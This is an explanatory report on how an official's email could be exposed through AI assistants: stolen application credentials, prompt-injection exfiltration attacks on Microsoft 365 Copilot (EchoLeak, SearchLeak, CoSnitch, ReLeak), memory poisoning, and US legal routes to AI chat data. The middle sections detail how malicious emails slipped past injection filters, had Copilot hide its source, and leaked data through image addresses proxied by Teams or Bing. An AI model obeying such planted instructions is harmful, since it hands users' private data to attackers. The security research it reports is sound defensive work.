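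Microsoft said that a successful sign-in does not prove data theft, and that it had found follow-on activity in "multiple" tenants, but it did not say how many. Huntress examined one tenant's audit log in detail and found no sign that anyone had opened mail or files. But IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that the log does not record some of the possible activity. ConnectWise was still checking with its customers for signs of access to their data when it began restoring the service.

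The group is known for data theft, and Microsoft says it has used applications to steal email before, so it probably wanted this access to steal data. But the public evidence from October shows only that the group could have read mail in at most several hundred of the tenants Huntress monitors, and in an unknown number elsewhere.

Hours before the main wave, a ConnectWise application in one customer's tenant made itself a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft 365. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one of which was Huntress's own security product. Huntress has not tied this to the people behind the later sign-ins, and the group may not have been responsible. Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in about 50 other organisations, but that looked more like ConnectWise's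 normal automation.

The figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute is also hard to interpret. Microsoft gives it as the pace of the ConnectWise campaign, but Kapko reports the same number as the peak of the failed password guessing a few days earlier. Huntress saw sign-ins at a few seconds per tenant, which works out to perhaps 20 a minute. The higher rate may include many attempts on the same tenants, or it may describe the password guessing instead.

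### The permission a connected assistant holds

Midnight Blizzard, Silk Typhoon and Storm-0940 all used applications that had standing permission in their victims' systems, and so did the criminals who stole Drift's tokens. An application with its own credential keeps working when nobody is signed in. Changing a user's password doesn't shut it out, and it doesn't trigger a second sign-in check on the user's phone. If the application normally reads a lot of mail, a thief who uses it to read more may be hard to notice.

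When the trade official links ChatGPT to her Gmail account, OpenAI stores a token that gives a similar permission. A spy who stole that token, and whatever else OpenAI's systems need to use it, could read the mailbox without signing in as her.

A simpler method would be to break into the official's ChatGPT account. The intruder could ask the assistant to find every email about tariffs, and it would use its existing permission to do so. Her ChatGPT password in effect also opens her mailbox, and she may have protected it less carefully than her email password. This theft could also be harder to spot, because a request made through ChatGPT would reach Google from OpenAI's usual servers, whereas Huntress noticed the ConnectWise sign-ins because they came from an unusual address.

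A spy might also steer the assistant with a malicious email, without stealing anything first, but that relies on flaws in the assistant itself.

### Where the comparison fails

The ConnectWise credential gave much more access than an ordinary user's connector. It opened every tenant that had approved the backup software, with permissions covering each whole organisation, while the official's token opens only her own account. A spy trying to read a whole ministry's mail through personal connectors would need a separate token for each person, and couldn't open the accounts of colleagues who hadn't set up a connector.

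That difference shrinks if the spy breaks into the provider, which holds tokens for many users. Drift's customers had also each approved their own connection, and the thieves still used hundreds of them. The difference also shrinks when an administrator connects an assistant to a shared document store for the whole organisation, as OpenAI allows, because that access is much closer to a backup service's.

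The comparison fits Copilot less well, because a ministry that turns it on doesn't give another supplier a credential. Intruders who have given themselves administrator rights could read the mail whether or not the ministry used Copilot.

Large AI providers may also guard their tokens better than a backup company or a maker of sales software. But Microsoft, which has far more experience than any AI company in protecting government email, lost a signing key to one foreign group and its executives' email to another within a year.

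The last difference is in how much risk an assistant adds. Many organisations have already approved dozens of applications, for backups, electronic signatures, scheduling and customer records, and any one of these could give a spy a way in, so adding an assistant may raise the risk only slightly. A private person who has never given any outside company access to her mail adds more risk when she connects an assistant, because a break-in at the assistant's provider could then expose her mailbox.

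## Can an outsider trick the assistant into handing over the data?

Security researchers have shown several times that one email or link can make Microsoft's Copilot send a user's private data to an attacker, who needs neither a password nor a stolen application permission. The researchers reported the flaws described below to Microsoft, which has fixed them all. No public evidence shows that a state has stolen data this way.

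### Why an assistant obeys a stranger's email

When the trade official asks Copilot to prepare her for tomorrow's meeting, the model receives one stream of text containing Microsoft's standing instructions, her request and the emails Copilot has retrieved. It generates its response from all of this text. Prompt injection works because the model may follow an instruction in one of those emails as though she had typed it.

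Hackers have long attacked databases similarly, by typing commands into web forms meant for a name or an address. Programmers can block most of those attacks because the input should have a fixed format, which software can check. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that such checks don't work reliably for prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed format. Emails also contain plenty of legitimate requests. If the foreign delegation writes "please send us your comments on the agenda by Friday", the official may well want her assistant to act on it.

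An injected instruction is enough to distort an answer, but theft takes more. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after the report it discusses, lists three conditions that together make theft possible:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

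Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant reads private mail, and anyone who knows the official's address can send it text, so an attacker's main problem is usually getting the data out. Any action that makes a computer contact an address the attacker chose can do this, such as sending an email, opening a web page or loading a picture. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot couldn't send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak, so the attackers needed another way to get the data out.

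### How EchoLeak got past each protection

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of an Israeli-founded security company, found it in January 2025. The flaw allowed a zero-click attack, which works without the victim opening or clicking anything the attacker sent. Only the ministry's staff could use its Copilot, so all the attacker could do was email the official and wait for her to ask Copilot a question.

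The email could do harm only if Copilot retrieved it. Copilot retrieves messages that seem relevant to the user's question, and an attacker can't be sure what that question will be. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own report, describes how the team wrote one long email covering many everyday office subjects and repeated the instructions under each. Copilot searches long messages in pieces, so questions on quite different subjects could each retrieve a piece containing the instructions.

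Microsoft had a filter that was supposed to stop such emails from reaching the model. It looked for text that seemed to give orders to an AI. The researchers wrote their email as if it were addressed to the person receiving it, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ravia says good collections of real injection attempts are scarce, which makes a filter like this hard to train. A stricter filter would also risk blocking a lot of normal office mail.

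The email told the model to pick the most sensitive information it could see and add it to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker. Whoever runs a website can see the full address of every request it receives, so anyone who followed the link would send the attacker the information. Microsoft had anticipated this too, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But the software, which recognised the common way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple notation Copilot uses to format text, missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.

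A link worked only if the user clicked it, so the researchers had Copilot put a picture in its answer instead. Browsers load pictures automatically, and the user's browser would request this one from the attacker's address, with the stolen text attached to the request.

The last protection was a list of websites from which the Copilot page could load pictures. The attacker's site wasn't on it, but several of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch content from any address it received. The browser requested the picture from Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's site. The researchers had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

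The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or picture.

EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's context: the conversation so far, the emails and files retrieved for the question, and details such as the user's name. What the attacker learned would therefore have depended on what the official asked. A question about her tariff position, unlike one about a lunch booking, might have given the attacker the most sensitive line in her notes, already picked out by the model.

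Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and the researchers published it in June. According to Ravia, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI product in real use. Willison finds it less novel, noting that similar thefts had already worked in a dozen products when the user clicked a link.

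### Three more attacks in 2026

Microsoft closed the particular gaps that EchoLeak used, but researchers kept finding others.

*SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data security company Varonis, describes a one-click attack on the business version of Copilot. The victim received a link to Copilot's search page that contained instructions. When she clicked it, Copilot followed them, searching her mail and putting what it found in the address of a picture. Microsoft's safeguard turned any such picture into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the picture by then. The request went through Bing, which was on the list of approved sites and fetched pictures from any address.

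In its demonstration, Varonis took the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time sign-in codes, which could let a thief into the victim's other accounts. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) points out that phishing filters may miss such a link because it leads to a genuine Microsoft site.

In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described a similar one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which users can connect to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. The instructions in the link finished running even if the user closed the tab at once. They made Copilot add the user's data to a web address on the attacker's site and then visit that address to summarise the page. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. By questioning Copilot, the researchers had found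 an undocumented setting that let the instructions run automatically. Copilot revealed the setting while explaining why automatic execution was impossible.

A one-click attack can take more data than EchoLeak could. The attacker writes the whole request, so they can tell the assistant to search for passwords or next week's appointments without waiting for the user to raise the subject.

On 3 December, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as a follow-up one year on. Each attack began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, even if the victim never opened it. Microsoft's injection filter again failed to stop the emails. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot wouldn't follow blunt commands but would follow instructions that looked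 like legitimate requests.

The three attacks differed in how the data left:

- Copilot put the data in a picture's address, and Bing passed it on to the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the research, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but had needed a click.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contained a link with the data in it. Microsoft's own background software then followed the link. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, even though nobody had opened the file.
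- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data straight to the attacker. It runs such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation described as having no network access.

Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, such as writing files and running code, and the researchers used them to get data out in new ways. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak.

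| Attack | What the victim had to do | How the data left | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Picture address, passed on by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | Reddy and Gujral |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Picture address, passed on by Bing | No date published | By 15 June 2026 | Varonis |
| CoSnitch | Click a link | Web page that Copilot visited | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Varonis |
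| ReLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Picture address, saved file or program | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Faisal |

Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch. A spy who had independently found either flaw could have used it during those months, and before then for as long as the flaw had existed.

Finding these flaws may also be getting easier. Antipov reports that the ReLeak team directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse why Copilot had refused them and adjust the next attempt. Storm-0940, the Chinese group behind the ConnectWise attack, already runs much of its hacking with AI agents and could presumably do the same.

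All four attacks targeted Microsoft products, which attract researchers because so many organisations use them. Other assistants are not necessarily safer, because any assistant that reads outside text alongside private data has the same underlying weakness. How easily someone can exploit it depends on the channels through which data can leave and how well the provider guards them.

### Planting false memories

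An attacker can also target the assistant's memory, which lasts longer than a single conversation. CoSnitch included an attack in which the researchers hid instructions in a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the instructions as a memory, returned a normal-looking summary, and drew on the false memory in later conversations. Changing the user's password or signing out of every device didn't remove the memory, because it belongs to the account. In one demonstration, the researchers planted a false memory that a known security flaw posed no risk.

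Companies already try something similar to sell products. Microsoft has seen many real attempts to make assistants remember a recommendation, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". These often use a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The button opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, and a hidden part of that request tells the assistant to remember, for example, that a certain company is the best supplier. These attempts show that people outside research labs are trying to plant memories in strangers' assistants, although they don't steal anything.

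In a July 2026 study, Torres and colleagues measured how well a similar attack, which they call GhostWriter, works by email. They assume an office assistant that saves what it learns from each new email or invitation. The attacker can only send messages and has no direct access to the assistant, its memory or the user's account.

In the main example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks the assistant to send that colleague a document, it sends the document to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need a trick with pictures or links to get the data out, because the user's own request makes the assistant send it.

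The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false information and retrieves it at the right moment. To make retrieval more likely, the attacker words the message to resemble requests the user might make. The attacker can't see those requests, so the researchers identified common topics in a public collection of Enron office emails. They then scored each message by its average similarity to those topics.

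In tests of five agents using four language models, the agents saved the false information to memory in about 98% of attempts, and it later influenced their behaviour about 60% of the time. Earlier studies had mostly assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly or talk to the assistant, which an outsider usually can't do.

The 98% figure depends on the assistant saving something from nearly every message it receives. ChatGPT blocks new memories from some sources, and a more selective assistant would probably be harder to fool. Purpose-built defences can also cut the success rate sharply. The 60% figure is in some ways more worrying, because the attacker had no control over what the user asked later.

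The study also distinguishes between outsiders, who know only what is on company websites and professional networking sites, and people who work with the target and know the names of colleagues and projects. An intelligence service may fall between the two, because if it has already stolen a colleague's mailbox, it can write to the trade official with an insider's knowledge.

### Has any state done this?

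No state is publicly known to have used prompt injection to steal data from someone's assistant. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to Ravia. The ReLeak team knew of no real attacks when it published, and Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. Google said in February 2026 that it had not seen state groups attack generative AI products directly.

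These statements aren't equally strong evidence. Microsoft runs the servers that EchoLeak's data passed through, so it was in a good position to check, although Ravia doesn't explain how it checked. Cato and Varonis can't see what happens inside most of Microsoft's customers. Google made its statement before SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak were published. State hackers have used AI since then, but in the cases that Anthropic and Microsoft reported in September and October, the hackers used it as a tool rather than tricking a victim's assistant.

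One explanation is that spies have easier ways to get more data. Forged tokens and stolen application credentials can open whole mailboxes, often in many organisations at once. EchoLeak would have given a spy only one short extract at a time, because a web address can hold only a few thousand characters in practice. It would also have produced nothing until the victim asked Copilot a useful question. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a single fix ends an attack for every customer, whereas flaws in software on people's own computers can remain useful for years after a fix comes out.

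Alternatively, some states may have done it without anyone noticing. The State Department caught Storm-0558 through its mail log, but an injection attack might not stand out there, because Copilot reads the official's mail on her behalf every day. Varonis says that in CoSnitch the outgoing request looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a web page. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes a related Copilot attack, also from 2026, in which later instructions came from the attacker's server, so finding the original link didn't reveal what the attacker had taken.

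These attacks leave some evidence. The malicious email stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it, and the saved copy of Copilot's answer might still contain the strange picture address. Varonis says a planted memory leaves "no forensic footprint", but also that the memory appears in Copilot's settings, where the user can find it. Varonis sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial reason to stress how hard these attacks are to detect. The evidence is of limited use until investigators know what to look for, and by the time researchers publish a flaw, an organisation may have deleted the relevant chats under its normal retention policy.

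There are no known cases of a state using these flaws, probably mostly because states have easier methods. A campaign against thousands of organisations would have sent many similar requests through Teams or Bing to the same few addresses, and Microsoft could have searched for them once it understood the flaw. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no state has used these flaws on a large scale.

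It is much weaker evidence about a handful of carefully chosen targets. A few odd requests among the enormous number that Bing handles would be easy to miss. Intelligence services also have people with the right skills. Ravia, who heads the team that found EchoLeak and ReLeak, was previously director of research at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. A zero-click attack suits a spy interested in one well-protected person, because it doesn't require the target to trust anyone and a failed attempt leaves only an unread email. The hackers who tricked Keir Giles, by contrast, needed weeks, and he could have become suspicious at any point.

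A foreign government negotiating with the trade official would have another advantage over an ordinary criminal. It knows the meeting's time and subject, and its delegation has a good reason to email her beforehand. When she asks her assistant to prepare her for the meeting, that email should be one of the first things the assistant retrieves.

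## What can United States authorities obtain from an AI provider, and how often do they?

A government with legal power over the provider can order the company to hand over what the assistant has stored, without having to trick the assistant. In the United States, police generally need a judge's warrant to read what someone has written to a chatbot. An intelligence agency can demand the same kind of conversations from a foreigner abroad, such as the trade official, by going to the provider without a warrant naming her. That power will last until March 2027 even if Congress does nothing.

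### The legal tools

US authorities have seven main ways to compel a provider to hand over data. Police and prosecutors use subpoenas, court orders, search warrants and wiretap orders. National Security Letters and the two tools created by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) are for national security investigations and intelligence collection. A warrant requires "probable cause", meaning facts that make it reasonably likely the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

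| Tool | What the government must show | What it reaches | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge | Account details, such as name and payment records | Usually, unless the law forbids it |
| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Other non-content data, such as records of use | Usually, unless the law forbids it |
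| Search warrant | Probable cause | Stored content | Usually, unless the law forbids it |
| Wiretap order | Probable cause, and reasons why ordinary methods won't work | New content as it passes, normally for up to 30 days | Normally after it ends |
| National Security Letter | An FBI official's statement that the data is relevant to a national security investigation; no judge | Limited information about who the user is | Rarely, because the FBI can forbid the company to say |
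| Individual FISA order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Content and non-content data | No, unless the government uses the evidence against them |
| Section 702 directive | Nothing about the individual to a judge; a court approves general procedures once a year | Content and non-content data of foreigners abroad | No, unless the government uses the evidence against them |

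What happens in practice depends partly on companies' own policies. Under its rules for government requests, OpenAI (2026) accepts a subpoena for account details but requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" for content. It promises to tell the user before disclosing anything unless the law prohibits that, and to tell them later if a gag order expires. Anthropic makes a similar promise. Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that lists a subpoena among the acceptable kinds of legal process.

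With a warrant for an assistant account, investigators can also get material that came from other services. If the trade official has linked ChatGPT to Gmail, they could use a warrant served on OpenAI to get any emails quoted in her chats, without approaching Google. They would probably need a separate warrant for any emails that exist only in Gmail.

An agency that doesn't yet have a warrant can ask the provider to preserve an account's data, and it doesn't need a judge's approval to ask. OpenAI will keep the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again, so a user who deletes a chat after the request arrives may not erase the provider's copy.

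### Does a law from 1986 cover an assistant?

The requirement for a warrant comes partly from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, when few people had email. The act restricts electronic communication services, which let people send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. A House committee report published by GovInfo gives Google, Microsoft and Facebook as modern examples.

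A chatbot company processes text for its users, so it fits the description of a remote computing service fairly well. It is less clear whether it also provides a communication service, since the user isn't communicating with another person. Pfefferkorn, who writes on surveillance law at Stanford, argues that this doesn't matter, because courts have for more than 20 years treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although only a computer replies. Courts have also counted search queries as content. She concludes that prompts and the model's answers are content too.

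The federal government seems to agree. An agent seeking a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025 cited the act's rules for both kinds of provider in a sworn statement. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old email warrant. The FBI also got a warrant for a suspect's Grok prompts, but that warrant is sealed, so the public can't see which law it relied on.

A court could still decide that the act does not cover chatbots. Lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference thought it probably does but acknowledged that its outdated definitions leave room for doubt, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. The act protects content at a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing. A provider that also trains its models on chats may not meet that condition, though the chats could still be protected if the provider qualifies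 as a communication service.

The act defines content broadly, as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Although it was not written with an assistant's memory in mind, this definition probably covers a note the assistant stored from the official's chats saying that she leads the tariff talks. Logs are harder to classify because OpenAI's enterprise logs mix the time of a request with search phrases and document titles. Investigators can get the time without a warrant, but if courts treat the phrases and titles as content, like search-engine queries, OpenAI would have to remove them before answering a subpoena for the log.

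A defendant also can't get evidence thrown out just because investigators violated the act, so the protection that matters most in a criminal trial is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The original cases involved bank records and dialled phone numbers. Applied strictly, the doctrine would let police read every conversation with a chatbot without a warrant, because the user has given the text to the provider.

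The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police conducted a search by obtaining at least seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. Such records reveal far more about a person than a bank statement does, and people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone.

The lawyers at the conference argued that chats have an even stronger claim to protection. People tell chatbots about their health, beliefs and relationships, and a provider's archive lets investigators read back through months of these conversations. It is less clear that chatbots are indispensable. The lawyers said they were becoming indispensable, but many people still manage without one, which isn't true of phones.

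They also warned that assistants with agents and plug-ins might get less protection than plain chatbots, because more companies handle the data. A prosecutor could argue that someone who connects her mail, calendar and files to an assistant can't expect any of it to stay private.

The Supreme Court has since made that argument harder. On 29 June 2026, it decided *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were near the scene. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* concerned days or months of location records, while *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours. The court still held, 6–3, that police had conducted a search.

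Okello Chatrie had turned on Google's location history himself, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Connecting a mailbox to an assistant is also a choice, and a court might now see it as just as ordinary.

*Chatrie* is about location, though. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) stresses how much the decision left to lower courts, many of which read *Carpenter* narrowly. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

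None of this gives the trade official much protection. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States. The Stored Communications Act applies regardless of nationality, so the FBI would need a warrant to get her chats from a US provider in a bribery investigation, but the National Security Agency (NSA) wouldn't need one to learn her negotiating position.

### Section 702 after its repeal

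Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from US companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets out whom the agencies may target and how they must handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the certification once a year. The agencies then pick targets without asking the court to approve each one, and direct providers to hand over the data.

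The US government estimates that it had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A target doesn't have to be suspected of wrongdoing. An official who leads trade talks for a foreign government would almost certainly qualify, because her government's plans are foreign intelligence.

On 11 June 2026, the House rejected an extension of the law to 2 July, and the law expired the next day. Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) attributes the rejection to a standoff over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Most House Democrats and a group of conservatives voted against the extension.

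Collection has continued regardless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers say the court approved the latest certification for one year in March 2026. The order is still secret, but the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank critical of the programme, calculates it runs until 17 March 2027.

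In the meantime, a provider could challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but the court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the court ruled that directives issued under that law were still binding. Companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

If Congress does nothing, after March the agencies will need an individual FISA order for each target, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign ministry is part of a foreign power, so the agencies could probably still get an order covering the trade official's work. The change would give more protection to a foreign journalist or academic who works for no government. It would also greatly reduce the number of targets, since a court could hardly examine 350,000 applications a year.

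Six days before the repeal, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. It isn't clear that such an order could force an unwilling American company to help.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act now, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the programme, said he had never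 felt so close to real reform.

The reform that Wyden and his allies most want would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. The requirement would matter a lot for Americans who write to people abroad, but it wouldn't protect the trade official, whose data the agencies could still collect and search without a warrant.

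### Is an AI company a "provider" under Section 702?

The government can send a Section 702 directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* reproduces the definition, which includes any remote computing service, as the Stored Communications Act of 1986 defines that term. An argument that the 1986 act covers a chatbot, and that police therefore need a warrant, also strengthens the case that intelligence agencies can send the chatbot's maker a directive without one.

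OpenAI appears to accept that it is subject to FISA. It tells users in its report for the second half of 2025 that the government can use FISA to request both content and non-content data. No public document shows that any AI company has received a directive under Section 702 of FISA for chatbot conversations, but such directives are secret, so we wouldn't expect to see one.

In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider covered by FISA Section 702 to include "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The change followed a case described in ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), in which the surveillance court and its appeal court decided that an unnamed business was not a covered provider for part of its service. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the New York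 Times reported that the business was a data centre.

The Senate Intelligence Committee called this change a "technical modification" in the *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Record, 2024). The Brennan Center for Justice replied that almost every business in the United States fits the new wording. It quoted Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer the surveillance court had appointed to advise it in the case, as saying that the government had drafted overly broad language because it wouldn't name the type of company it wanted to cover.

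The new wording probably changed little for large AI providers, since the older definition already covered them. It matters more for companies that host or maintain AI systems. An agency might now approach a data centre that rents machines to an AI company, or a firm that maintains a ministry's own AI servers, even if neither offers a communication service.

Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate committee, promised to narrow the definition. The text he backed, which Restore the Fourth reproduces, would have limited the 2024 addition to the type of service in the secret case. Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Three bills introduced in 2026 take different approaches:

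- H.R. 8035 would renew Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 wording.
- S. 3893 would narrow the definition and require a warrant for searches about Americans.
- H.R. 7816, the Bill Sponsor's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026), would also require warrants and would end the 2024 changes to the definition.

Even if the pre-2024 definition were restored, it would still cover remote computing services, which very likely include OpenAI and Anthropic.

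### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

In October 2025, Forbes reported on a federal warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, was looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent on one of the sites that they had been using ChatGPT, and investigators then asked OpenAI for information about the person who had entered particular prompts.

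Gizmodo notes that the prompts seem to have had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. They were useful because OpenAI could match them to an account, as a phone company can match a number to a subscriber. In passages carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Forbes calls this the first public example of a "reverse AI prompt request", in which authorities start with the text of a prompt and look for the person who wrote it.

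It was the first known warrant of its kind, but Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that others may still be under seal, as this one was until shortly before Forbes found it.

The warrant covered a single user, but Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI can find the account that entered a certain prompt, it can probably list every account that did. An agency could then, without knowing any names beforehand, ask who has been discussing a confidential negotiating paper. OpenAI's policy rules out such requests because agencies must identify the account "unambiguously".

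Google's experience suggests that requests to AI providers might grow quickly if the companies cooperate. After Google began answering warrants for data on every phone in an area, these grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

### How many requests do the companies receive?

Governments ask AI companies for data much less often than they ask the big email providers, but the number of requests is rising fast. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received no requests of any kind in the first half of 2025 and two for content in the second half, the latest period covered when it updated its transparency page in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

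| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 | Anthropic |

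The companies don't always comply. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of its 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but for only one of its ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data for both of its content requests, which covered eight accounts, and for seven of its 20 other requests.

OpenAI received 794 requests from all governments in the first half of 2026, whereas Google was already receiving roughly 50,000 from US authorities alone every six months in the early 2020s. OpenAI's content requests amounted to about one for every 5.5 million weekly ChatGPT users, based on a late-2025 figure of about 800 million users cited by Winston & Strawn (2025). Investigators have been requesting email for decades and may only now be starting to consider chatbots.

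These figures cover requests from police and governments around the world, without identifying which came from US agencies. They don't show whether a provider handed over one chat or years of them, or whether the data included stored memories or passages from a connected mailbox. Google and Microsoft publish totals for the whole company, so requests for Gemini or Copilot conversations can't be told apart from requests for email. Anthropic encourages agencies to go directly to the business customer, and its count excludes demands that a ministry or employer answers itself.

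US law doesn't let companies publish exact numbers of national security requests, so they report broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 requests, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic's latest range, for 2024, is 0 to 99. These ranges don't show whether either company received any requests.

Still, US agencies used these powers against at most 249 OpenAI accounts in that half-year, while Section 702 had about 350,000 targets in 2025. So compelled collection from OpenAI was at most a tiny part of US surveillance. Agencies can demand a foreign official's email from Google or Microsoft, and may have seen little reason to ask OpenAI as well. That could change as officials put more of their thinking into assistants and less into email.

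### Chats that a court told OpenAI to keep

A provider can only hand over data it still has, but a court can make it keep more than it planned to. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and the duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025.

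The Times had no interest in most of these people, but for more than four months, a copyright dispute preserved chats that users believed they had deleted. An agency with a valid order for a particular user could have demanded that person's deleted chats, though no public record suggests that an intelligence agency obtained any of them.

### What companies report without being asked

AI companies send far more user data to the authorities on their own initiative than in response to requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for child abuse reports, and Anthropic made 15,079. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user as well as the illegal material. The center reviews the reports and passes them to police.

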